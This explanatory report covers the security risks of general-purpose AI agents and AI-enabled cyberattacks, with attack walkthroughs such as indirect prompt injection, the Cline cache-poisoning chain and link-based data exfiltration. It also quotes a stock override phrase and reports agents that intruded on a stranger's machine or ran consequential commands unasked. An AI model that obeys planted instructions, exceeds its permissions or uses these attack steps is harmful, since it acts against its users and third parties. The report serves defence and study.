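# Security risks of AI systems that perform many tasks, and the use of AI in cyberattacks

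## What do "general-purpose AI" and "AI-enabled cyberattack" mean?

A general-purpose AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is software built on one trained model that can perform many different tasks, including some that its makers did not specify in advance. An AI-enabled cyberattack is an attack on computers or networks in which AI does part of the work, such as finding a weak point, writing the malicious program or operating inside the victim's network. The two subjects are related because a system that can read mail, browse the web, write code and run programs is useful to both office workers and intruders. Anyone who takes control of such a system can also use everything it has access to.

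People were breaking into computers decades before there were AI models to help them, so all but a few of the terms needed to describe an AI-enabled attack come from ordinary computer security.

### From a spam filter to an agent

A spam filter takes only emails as input and labels each one as spam or not spam. If an attacker fools it, a junk message lands in an inbox. Many AI models used to work this way. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that can return only "weapon" or "non-weapon".

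An AI assistant in the filter's place would read the same email, but it could also summarise it, search the web for the sender, write a reply, and run a short program on the attached spreadsheet. A single product can do all of these jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, defines general-purpose AI by this variety of tasks. Its definition also covers image generators, robot controllers and models that predict the structure of proteins. Systems that work with language and code matter most for computer security.

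It helps to distinguish models from systems. In that survey's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters, web access and connections to other applications. Flaws can occur in a model or in the system around it, and a fix for one may not help the other.

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It cannot send an email or open a file. It becomes an AI agent when a developer connects it to tools and lets it choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Four things go into this: the model, a set of instructions, the tools, and a loop that joins them. Rescorla describes the loop with a request to book a meeting with two colleagues, Alice and Bob:

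1. An ordinary program, the wrapper, sends the user's request to the model, along with a list of the available tools and a description of each.
2. The model answers with a specially structured piece of text that names a tool, here one that checks calendars.
3. The wrapper runs that tool and passes the result back to the model as more text, usually without telling the user.
4. The model reads when Alice and Bob are free and names a second tool, which creates the invitation.
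5. When no further tool is needed, the model writes a normal reply, and the wrapper shows it to the user.

A developer can make the agent more capable by adding tools. Each tool comes with a description, so the model doesn't need retraining to use it. One tool might look up the weather, and another might run any command on the user's computer with all of the user's permissions. Whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or a stranger's email, enters the model as text, just as the user's request did. This makes the agent vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model treats an outsider's text as an instruction.

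US government documents from late 2026 may call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, because President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Elsewhere, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. But the order applies the term to whatever US law already called artificial intelligence, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). That legal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including spam filters. Agencies have not been consistent, and both terms often appear on the same web page. When the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns of attack software that uses "super intelligence (SI)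 agents" in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), it means AI agents of the kind just described.

### How an ordinary intrusion unfolds

Security specialists usually say that defenders protect three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means that nobody can change the data, or the programs that handle it, without permission. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. A thief who copies a payroll database breaks confidentiality, a clerk who secretly raises their own salary in it breaks integrity, and a criminal who locks everyone out of it on payday breaks availability.

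Nearly all software contains mistakes. A mistake that weakens security is a vulnerability, and the code or method that takes advantage of it is an exploit. The vendor's correction is a patch. A vulnerability that attackers use before the vendor knows of it, or before a patch exists, is a zero-day, so called because the vendor has had no days to fix it. Customers remain exposed until they install the patch, and its release shows attackers where the flaw was.

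Suppose a criminal group targets an accounting firm with sixty employees. The group starts by reading the firm's website and its employees' public profiles, and listing which of its machines can be reached from the internet (*reconnaissance*). It rents a server to work from (*resource development*). One of the firm's machines is a gateway for remote logins. The manufacturer released a patch for a flaw in the gateway nine days ago, but the firm has not installed it. The group uses an exploit for that flaw to get in (*initial access*). A phishing email, which tricks an employee into opening an attachment or typing a password into a fake page, might also have worked.

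The group now runs its own code on the gateway (*execution*) and adds a hidden account so that a restart will not lock it out (*persistence*). The gateway holds little worth stealing, but the group finds an administrator's password there (*credential access*) and uses it to gain wider permissions (*privilege escalation*). It then looks for other machines (*discovery*) and logs in to the file server. This spread from the first compromised machine to others in the same network is called *lateral movement*. This step matters most to the firm because the file server holds its clients' tax records.

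The remaining steps may go quickly. The group gathers the records (*collection*), copies them to its rented server (*exfiltration*), then encrypts the originals and demands money for the key (*impact*). Copying the records breaches their confidentiality, and encrypting the originals takes away their availability. Throughout the attack, the group controls the compromised machines from outside (*command and control*), disguises its activity as normal traffic (*stealth*), and switches off the logging that would have recorded it (*defense impairment*).

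The terms in italics are the fifteen tactics of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. MITRE (2026), the American non-profit organisation that runs it, describes its contents as "grounded in real-world observations". MITRE defines a tactic as the "why" of an action, such as wanting to obtain passwords. A technique is a way of doing this, such as copying them out of the operating system's memory. The release described in MITRE's *Updates* of October 2026 lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks. Real intrusions follow the order of the tactics only roughly, since attackers skip some and repeat others on each new machine. Research from before the spring of 2026 counts fourteen tactics, because MITRE had not yet split "defense evasion" into stealth and defense impairment, a change described in its *Updates* of April 2026.

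ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of human attackers' habits, fits AI-enabled attacks fairly well. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had banned for malicious cyber activity. All 13,873 actions they recorded matched existing ATT&CK categories. CISA likewise holds that attackers who use AI agents exploit the same vulnerabilities with the same techniques as before, but faster and against more targets. However, Guru and colleagues also found that ATT&CK had no entry for an AI system that links the stages of an attack and decides by itself which to try next. MITRE's October release of ATT&CK added techniques that involve AI, along with an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

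### Target, tool and unintended intruder

AI can appear in a security incident in several ways, and news coverage often runs them together.

An AI system can be the target of an attack. For example, an attacker might send a company's email assistant a message with hidden instructions. When an employee asks for a summary, the assistant forwards private emails to the attacker. Other attackers act earlier, corrupting the data a system relies on or altering one of its components before anyone installs it.

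An AI system can also be the attacker's tool. The accounting firm's intruders might have asked a model to write their exploit, or had an agent search the network. Such an attack is possible even if the firm uses no AI and runs nothing newer than a fifteen-year-old file server.

Finally, an AI system can break into a computer without anyone intending it to. For example, a user might ask an agent to test the defences of a practice machine. The agent, unable to reach that machine, might find one with a similar name that belongs to a stranger, and break into it instead. The stranger is a victim and may suffer real damage, but there is no attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, classes such events as "no-adversary autonomous action", separately from prompt injection and misuse. According to Rescorla, they can happen because conventional software follows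 rules that programmers wrote, whereas even a trained model's designers cannot reliably predict how it will behave on new input, and its behaviour can differ between two runs of the same request.

The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because catching criminals doesn't prevent an agent from intruding on a system by accident. Making that agent better behaved also doesn't stop a criminal who runs a different model. In this report, "malicious AI" means AI that someone builds or uses to cause harm on purpose, which excludes accidental intrusions by an agent. A single incident can involve more than one role. A company's coding agent is both target and tool when an attacker takes it over with a planted instruction and then has it search the company's network for passwords.

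### How much of the attack does the AI carry out?

"AI-enabled" cyberattacks vary in how much of the work the AI does. At the low end, a person asks a chatbot to explain a vulnerability or draft some code, then carries out the intrusion themselves. In more automated attacks, an AI agent scans the network, tries the exploit and reports back, while a person picks the victim and decides when to go on. In the most automated attacks, the AI is given a target and a goal and runs the whole intrusion unattended, including stealing the data.

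*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) offers a finer scale, adapting the car industry's levels of driving automation into six levels that run from a specialist working without tools to a system that needs no human under any conditions. As of mid-2025, the top level had not been reached. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews several scales for agents in general, at least one of them also adapted from driving automation, and notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

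*The Agent Incident Registry* grades autonomy by the authority an agent actually exercised in the event, regardless of its ability or what its maker advertises. A simple bot from 2022 that picked out text and posted it online without human review counts as fully autonomous. A far more capable coding agent from 2025, made by Replit, issued several consequential commands without asking, but counts as semi-autonomous because it was carrying out a task its user had given it. The same model can therefore fall anywhere on the scale, depending on the software around it and how closely a person is watching.

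Specialists label the same case differently. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which the attackers had used its models for 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Guru and colleagues, who work from Anthropic's own data, write that the attackers used the AI "not as an advisor, but as an autonomous operator". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies what is evidently the same campaign as "semi-autonomous". Both descriptions are defensible, but if people still made the critical decisions, the campaign belongs with directed work, near the autonomous end of that category. According to the survey, there was no known real attack, as of February 2026, that an AI system had carried out alone from start to finish. Full autonomy would matter, according to the survey, because an attacker who needs no people for the work can run as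 many intrusions at once as the computers allow.

### Why the same skill serves both sides

Much of this work is dual-use, meaning that it serves defence and attack equally well. Finding software flaws is the clearest example. Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a serious memory error in a widely used database program, the kind of error that can let an attacker take control of a computer. To find such a flaw, a person or AI agent reads the code, guesses what input the programmer failed to expect, enters it, and checks whether the program crashes. These steps are the same for defenders and attackers. A defender then sends the input that caused the crash to the program's maintainers as proof that it needs a patch, while an attacker starts developing an exploit from the same input.

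A developer who wants to prevent misuse can therefore learn little about a user's intent from the request itself. A hospital's security team and a gang planning to extort the hospital could both ask a model to "find the bug in this code", and a model that refuses everyone leaves the hospital worse off. Some developers have begun to look at who is asking instead. Anthropic, for example, sends the riskier dual-use requests through a verification programme so that people can keep using its models for defensive work.

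## Why does an AI system that performs many tasks have more ways to be attacked?

An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can put something into a system or get something out. A spam filter has a small attack surface because it only takes in email and outputs a label. An AI assistant has a much larger one because an attacker can leave a message in any source it reads, and that message might trigger any of its tools.

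An ordinary office computer also runs many programs on files from many places, and companies have learned to tolerate the risk. Language models add a weakness that well-built older software avoids, and several of the other problems result from it.

### Instructions and data arrive as one stream of text

Web developers have known about a simpler version of this weakness, called SQL injection, for nearly thirty years. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a query, the visitor can type SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

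Prompt injection is named after SQL injection. The software developer Simon Willison popularised the term in 2022 for attacks on programs that mix trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that many people now confuse it with jailbreaking, in which users get around a model's restrictions. Jailbreaking may embarrass the vendor, but prompt injection lets an outsider act against the user.

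The remedy for SQL injection doesn't work for language models, because they have no separate channel for commands. A model receives one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. An applicant adds hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview. The model may comply, because the recruiter's question and the applicant's text reach it in the same form. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix.

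Developers put tags around the parts of a prompt to mark who wrote them, but models seem to treat the tags as one clue among several. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* describes a 2026 experiment by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. They wrote forbidden requests and added text in the style of a model's private reasoning, stating that policy allowed the request. Some models treated the forged reasoning as their own. When the researchers reworded it to keep the meaning but lose the style, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. These attacks were jailbreaks, typed in by the user, but the same confusion about who wrote the text makes prompt injection possible.

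Until 2023, most research assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an outsider could attack someone else's assistant by planting text where the assistant would later read it. They called this indirect prompt injection. They built a mock assistant on GPT-4 and gave it tools for searching, opening web addresses, handling email, looking up contacts and keeping notes. They prepared all the content in advance, so nothing reached a real system. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, by putting instructions in invisible comments on a web page open in the browser.

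In one test, the mock assistant read an email containing malicious instructions, looked up the user's contacts and sent the instructions on to them, as a computer worm would. Another injection made the assistant fetch new instructions from the attacker's server. A third was stored in the assistant's notes and took effect again after the researchers reset the assistant and asked it to read the notes. The instructions injected into Bing Chat were to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. After a question about the weather, it asked about the user's plans and job, learned that the user was a journalist, and eventually offered a link with the name encoded in it.

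Bing Chat blocked some hostile prompts when a user typed them but followed them when they came from a web page. Attacks on GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, were much less reliable and lost most of their effect inside larger programs. The demonstrations were qualitative, so they show that the attacks could work but give little evidence of how often. The models are also long obsolete. However, an attack from July 2026, also in Willison's collection, closely resembles the email worm. Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot copy them into the next document it helped write. Microsoft had 144 days' notice before Måløy published but still had no fix for the whole class of attack.

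### Nobody can write down every correct response

An engineer can test a spam filter by running it on ten thousand emails that people have already labelled and counting the errors. An assistant has no equivalent set of correct answers, because the right response to an email can depend on facts outside the text. For example, if an email says "please send the signed contract to our new address", the user probably wants the assistant to do this if the sender is the real supplier but not if the sender is a fraudster, and the two emails may be identical word for word.

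Without a full specification, developers rely on lists of what to block or allow, and attackers look for what the lists omit. David C warns against filters for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Lists of safe commands have similar gaps. Snowflake, a data company, let its Cortex agent run the command `cat` without asking for approval, because `cat` normally just displays a file. In March 2026 the security firm PromptArmor described how an instruction at the bottom of a project's README file led the agent to run a `cat` command with other commands nested inside it. The nested commands downloaded a program from the attacker and ran it. Snowflake has since fixed the flaw.

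In *Fundamental Risks in the Current Deployment of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Mario Fritz, who worked with Greshake on the 2023 experiments, prefers mathematical guarantees that rule out a class of attack for good over lists and tests. He points to differential privacy, which provably limits what published statistics can reveal about any one person. But a proof needs an exact statement of the property to prove, such as "No single record changes the result by more than this amount." Nobody has an equally exact version of "The assistant does what its user would have wanted" that covers every email a stranger might send.

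### Abilities the task does not need

A conventional program for sorting bug reports contains no code for installing software. If an attacker fools it, the result is a badly sorted report. If a developer gives the same job to a general-purpose agent, the agent keeps its other abilities unless someone removes them.

Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, used Claude to sort the bug reports that anyone could file on its GitHub page. Sorting requires reading and labelling. Cline's configuration also let the agent run any command. The security researcher Adnan Khan worked out what an attacker could do with this, and Willison gives the steps:

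1. The attacker files a report whose title tells the agent to install a helper tool before going on.
2. Claude installs it, and the attacker's code runs.
3. The sorting job holds no important passwords, but it shares a cache, a store of saved files, with the job that builds Cline's nightly releases. The attacker's code stuffs the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the old files, then leaves altered ones in their place.
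4. The nightly job loads the altered files, which steal the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

Khan reported the problem, and Cline was slow to respond. An anonymous attacker then published a tampered release of Cline. It only installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, on users' machines, but the attacker could have used the same access to install something far more harmful.

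Cline could have removed the ability to run commands by changing a setting, but other abilities are part of the model. Greshake and colleagues had Bing Chat persuade users that they had won a gift card and must verify their account. They didn't tell it how to be persuasive, but it added a time limit to the offer. The attacker didn't need to know anything about sales pressure, and a developer could hardly train that knowledge out of a model that people also use to write advertisements.

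### The confused deputy

Computer scientists described the problem of misused authority long before language models existed. In Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the program that misused its authority was a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run. It belonged to Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Customers could name a file where the compiler would write debugging notes. To collect usage statistics, Tymshare also gave the compiler permission to write files in a system directory, which contained the company's billing records.

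One customer told the compiler to save its debugging notes to the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the notes overwrite the bills.

Hardy concluded that the problem arose because the compiler held some authority from the customer and some from Tymshare, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. Checking file names wouldn't have solved this, since the directory held other sensitive files and would gain more. The code that wrote the debugging notes had been correct until someone gave the compiler a new permission for an unrelated purpose. Hardy's solution was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A customer with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for it to pass to the compiler.

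Like the compiler, an AI assistant acts with its user's authority while processing text from strangers. David C calls it "inherently confusable". Hardy could repair the compiler by making it specify whose authority it was using for each file. But a language model infers whose wishes it is carrying out from text that the attacker has partly written. David C therefore advises designers to assume the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call.

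Something similar happened at Meta, according to reports that Willison collected in June 2026. Hackers asked its AI support bot to link other people's Instagram accounts to a new email address, and the bot did so. The hackers used no hidden instructions or clever wording, and Willison doubts that the case counts as prompt injection. The bot had authority over all of the accounts and used it for anyone who asked, including hackers who had no authority over them.

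### The lethal trifecta

Stealing data through an assistant takes three things, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. The email assistant Superhuman had all three. In January 2026, researchers showed that when a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one hostile email could make the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails, some financial or medical, to the attacker's Google Form. Superhuman fixed the flaw quickly.

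This theft fails if any one of the three is missing. The ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove, though finding every route is harder than it looks. A program that loads an image from a web address contacts whoever owns that address, and can pass on information in the address itself. Anthropic had tried to prevent this in Claude's chat product by restricting which addresses Claude could open, but Claude could still follow links on a page it had already fetched. In July 2026 Ayush Paul described a site with a link for every letter of the alphabet and a notice telling AI assistants to spell out their user's name by following the links one letter at a time. The site's owner could then read the name from the sequence of visits. The same method also revealed the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following such links.

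A general-purpose assistant tends to acquire all three ingredients because each makes it more useful. Users often combine them without noticing. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, lets users add a mail tool from one company and a web tool from another, and neither company sees the combination. GitHub's own connector had all three ingredients in one product because it could read public bug reports that anyone could write, open private code, and publish changes where others could see them.

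Willison's test is about data theft, but the Meta hackers took over accounts, and the Snowflake and Cline attacks ran hostile programs. An assistant that meets only two of the test's three conditions can still delete files or spend money on a stranger's behalf.

### Counting the paths

Suppose an assistant reads four kinds of outside content (email, web pages, shared documents and calendar invitations) and can take five kinds of action (send an email, edit a file, create an appointment, open a web address and run a program). Text from any of the four sources might trigger any of the five actions, so there are 4 × 5 = 20 paths by which a stranger could cause an action. The spam filter, with one source and one action, has one path. If the assistant's owner adds one more source and one more action, the number of paths rises from 20 to 30.

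This count is a crude measure. A path from a calendar invitation to a new appointment matters much less than one from a web page to running a program. The count also misses attacks in stages, such as the one in Greshake and colleagues' experiment, where an instruction stored in the assistant's notes took effect in a later session. But the count does explain why the work of checking an assistant grows faster than its list of features.

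Repetition also helps the attacker. Say that each hostile message has a 1% chance of success, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance that 200 messages all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 13%, if the attempts are independent. So the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

If a defence stops 99% of attacks, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting through at least once by the 69th message, and can send that many within an afternoon.

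The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is a large assumption. Suppose a certain message always works on one assistant in a hundred, because of how its owner set it up, and never works on the others. The average success rate is still 1%, but sending the message 200 times to one randomly chosen assistant has only a 1% chance of working, because every copy gets the same result. Sending it to 200 different assistants has an 87% chance of working at least once, as the formula predicts. The formula therefore describes bulk attacks better than repeated attempts on one victim.

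A serious attacker targeting a single victim would change the message after each failure, making later attempts more likely to succeed. David C expects attackers to need this kind of practice, and points out that it gives defenders a chance to detect them, because failed tool calls leave traces. If someone notices the traces and cuts the attacker off, the remaining attempts cannot succeed.

One public experiment suggests that the success rate per attempt is far below 1% for some current systems. In 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an OpenClaw assistant and try to make it leak a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with written rules against revealing secrets or running commands in response to an email. Willison reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and nobody succeeded. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance of all 6,000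 failing would be less than one in 10^26. By a standard rule of thumb, zero successes in 6,000 tries means the true rate is below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. Even at 0.05%, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed. These estimates also apply only to the kinds of message the volunteers thought of sending. Willison was surprised by the result but still advises against using such an assistant where an attack could do irreversible damage.

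### One model and many products

If a company writes its own spam filter, an attacker who finds a flaw in it has beaten only that filter. But thousands of products now run on a few AI models. A prompt injection that works on one product may also work on others that use the same model, though each product's instructions and filters may change the outcome.

Models from one developer can share weaknesses in less obvious ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send customers their models' private reasoning in encrypted form. In August 2026 researchers reported that every model in a family used the same encryption key. They gave an encrypted block from a strong model to a weaker model in the same family, then jailbroke the weaker model so that it wrote out the contents. Even if a company chose the model most resistant to attack, that model's reasoning could be exposed through another model the company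 had never used. The developers appear to have fixed this flaw.

Changing supplier only partly solves the problem. Willison's list of products in which researchers had demonstrated data theft by mid-2025 includes ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, Mistral's Le Chat and xAI's Grok. These run on models from several companies, so the common weakness lies in how language models handle text. Sharing a model also helps defenders, because a developer who makes a hosted model more resistant protects every product that uses it, without waiting for thousands of customers to install a patch.

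Products also share the software that connects models to other systems, and attackers have had more success with this software than with the models themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, found leading models "highly resilient to direct compromise", while the libraries and add-ons around them were often easier targets. In March a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for tampering with several widely used open-source projects, including LiteLLM, a gateway that lets a program use models from many companies. The group planted software that collected passwords and access keys from the machines where developers built their products. It then made money from the stolen credentials through partnerships with ransomware and extortion gangs.

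This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker corrupts a component that the victims then install. Criminals attacked ordinary software this way long before LiteLLM existed. A gateway to many models is an especially good target because its users' machines may hold keys to all of them. OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, carry a similar risk. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers distribute malicious packages disguised as skills. Because OpenClaw has wide access to its owner's computer, a malicious skill can find and copy files from it. OpenClaw now scans every skill in its public marketplace.

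Google Threat Intelligence Group also said that intruders who reach a company's internal AI systems could use them to find sensitive information or move deeper into the network, though it had not yet seen this in these cases.

### The Binance theft

Five months later, intruders at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance did use one of the company's own AI tools. Markovic (2026) describes the attack in *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist*, drawing on Binance's incident report.

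The attack began in June 2026, when an engineer who worked on Binance's wallet systems installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for adding software to Macs, while looking for an AI coding tool. Binance replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but by then the attackers knew the engineer's role and the names of colleagues. In September they approached a second employee with a fake job offer. After two interviews and a video call, the employee downloaded a coding test onto a company computer. The test contained malware that Binance's security software did not recognise.

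On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines. One belonged to the engineer from June and held a token for deploying programs on Binance's systems. On 29 October the attackers deployed their own program, reached the service that authorises payments from Binance's wallets, and took about $6.34 billion. Other companies helped freeze nearly $3 billion of it within a day. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group.

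Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, drew on Binance's findings to argue that the new element in the theft was Binance's own AI, not any AI the attackers may have had. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal described the other steps as classic and said that "none of it required a model". Two weeks earlier, the day after the theft, Eric Schiffer had said in Sinkewicz (2026), *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, that it pointed to a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking".

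Segal's reading fits the known steps better. The attackers could still have used an AI model to write the malware or prepare the interviews, even if they didn't need one. Segal also has a commercial interest in this kind of case, because Cybore sells a system that looks for suspicious activity in video calls. But a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter and an overly broad permission are enough to explain most of the theft.

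It is harder to say which weakness the AI tool contributed. Segal's description, that the attackers used it "as part of reaching two more engineers' computers", fits two explanations equally well, and they call for quite different remedies. The attackers may have planted an instruction that turned the tool into a confused deputy, or they may simply have used the tool from the hijacked computer, as the employee might have done. In the second case, the model could have followed its instructions perfectly, and the fault would lie in how much the tool let one employee's account reach.

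### Does breadth also protect?

Some older research on image recognition suggested that doing several tasks might make a system harder to fool. In the attacks it studied, an attacker makes a network misread an image by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks to do several tasks on the same image, such as labelling objects and estimating distances. Attacks became harder as the attacker had to disrupt more of these tasks at once. Training on several tasks also tended to make the network more robust on each one.

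For each task, some direction of change to the pixels does the most damage. If M tasks have worst directions that are equally harmful and unrelated to each other, the best single change for attacking them all does, on average, only 1/√M as much damage to each task (half as much for four tasks) as an attack aimed at that task alone.

Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, found that the benefit was unreliable and depended heavily on which tasks were chosen. Adding tasks indiscriminately could give a false sense of security. Neither result is strong evidence about assistants, because the geometric argument applies to an attacker who has to disrupt every task, whereas someone attacking an office assistant needs only one of its tools to go wrong.

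Narrow systems also have a poor security record. Hardy's compiler, which had one job, is an example. SQL injection worked on web forms that only looked up a record, and breaches continued for a decade before safer methods became normal. David C's CV screener also has a single task, but an applicant can fool it because it contains a general-purpose model. Its narrow job limits the damage to an interview that the applicant didn't deserve.

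A broad model can also recognise some attacks, which Hardy's compiler could not do. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger tricked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into running malware from a downloaded archive. In a few runs Claude detected the compromise and tried to shut the malware down. A separate AI model, which Anthropic uses to approve or refuse the agent's commands, had let the malware start but refused Claude's command to stop it.

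## How well can such systems be protected from hostile instructions?

Developers have two strategies against prompt injection. They can try to keep hostile text from influencing the model, by training the model to ignore it or by filtering it out beforehand. Or they can assume that some attacks will succeed, and design the surrounding software so that the model can then do little harm. Many products combine the two. Researchers have attacked trained models and filters intensively, but the protective software much less.

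### Training and filters

In safety training, a developer gives the model many tasks in which an email, file or web page contains a hostile instruction, and rewards it for ignoring that instruction and finishing the user's task. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes one such effort, the Instruction Hierarchy, which aims to teach models to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted ones. A language model has no separate channel for commands, so it relies on its training to make this distinction, and no other software enforces it.

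A detector is a second model, usually a small one, that reads incoming text and flags anything resembling an attack. A company can add one without retraining its main model, and can update it quickly when a new attack appears. But a strict detector also blocks harmless text. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests a detector called PIGuard on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an old OpenAI model. In a set of GitHub tasks, PIGuard stopped every attack from a fixed list, but 11.7% got through when the researchers generated new ones. With no attack present, the detector reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 65% to 30%.

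Most published figures for such defences come from AgentDojo, a test that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It puts an agent in a simulated workplace with email, a bank account, Slack messages and travel bookings. The agent gets an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, and the test places a hostile instruction somewhere the agent is likely to look. Researchers count how many tasks the agent completed and how many attacks worked. In *PromptArmor* (2025), a paper on a defence of the same name, 54.5% of the attacks worked against an unprotected agent.

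AgentDojo has a flaw that affects the count of completed tasks. In an example from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the hostile text replaces the contents of the bill the user wants to pay, so no agent could complete the task, however well it resisted the attack.

### What happens when attackers adapt

AgentDojo's bigger limitation is that it uses a short, fixed list of attacks. The attacks are older than most of the defences tested against them, and a developer can tune a defence until it stops everything on the list. A real attacker, by contrast, tries something else when an attempt fails.

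Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much difference this makes. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences and attacked each with methods that could adapt to it. Some of the attacks were automated, and others came from an online competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Ten of the 12 appear below with the results for prompt injection:

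| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect hostile text | Above 90% |
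| PIGuard | Detects hostile text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the outside text distracts a model from a simple test | Every case tested |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. The other two defences were designed to stop jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks beat them at least 98% of the time. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already bypassed eight defences, with success rates above 50%, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*.

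These percentages don't predict how often a typical criminal would succeed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power, and the automated attacks on detectors received the detector's confidence level after each attempt. An outsider emailing a stranger's assistant gets far less feedback. Inside knowledge can also matter, since attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when they ignored the defence's design and 95% of the time when they exploited it. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defence, because they block unsophisticated attacks and take few resources to run.

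### How often attacks succeed on recent models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, has run a series of public competitions on indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used office and shopping tools, wrote code, or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. For example, an email assistant might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

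The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, at least one attack on Opus 4.5 worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. The correlation between a model's capability and its safety was weak enough to be due to chance, and the developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

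Participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could read the agent's conversation up to that point, and they knew exactly which action they needed to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. But the limit holds only for attackers about as skilled as the participants, and a stronger attacker soon appeared.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced a model trained solely to attack other models. OpenAI rebuilt the competition's scenarios and ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, while human participants had found one in 13%. Nine months earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that people were more effective than automated attacks. GPT-Red also successfully attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, causing it to cut prices and cancel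 another customer's order.

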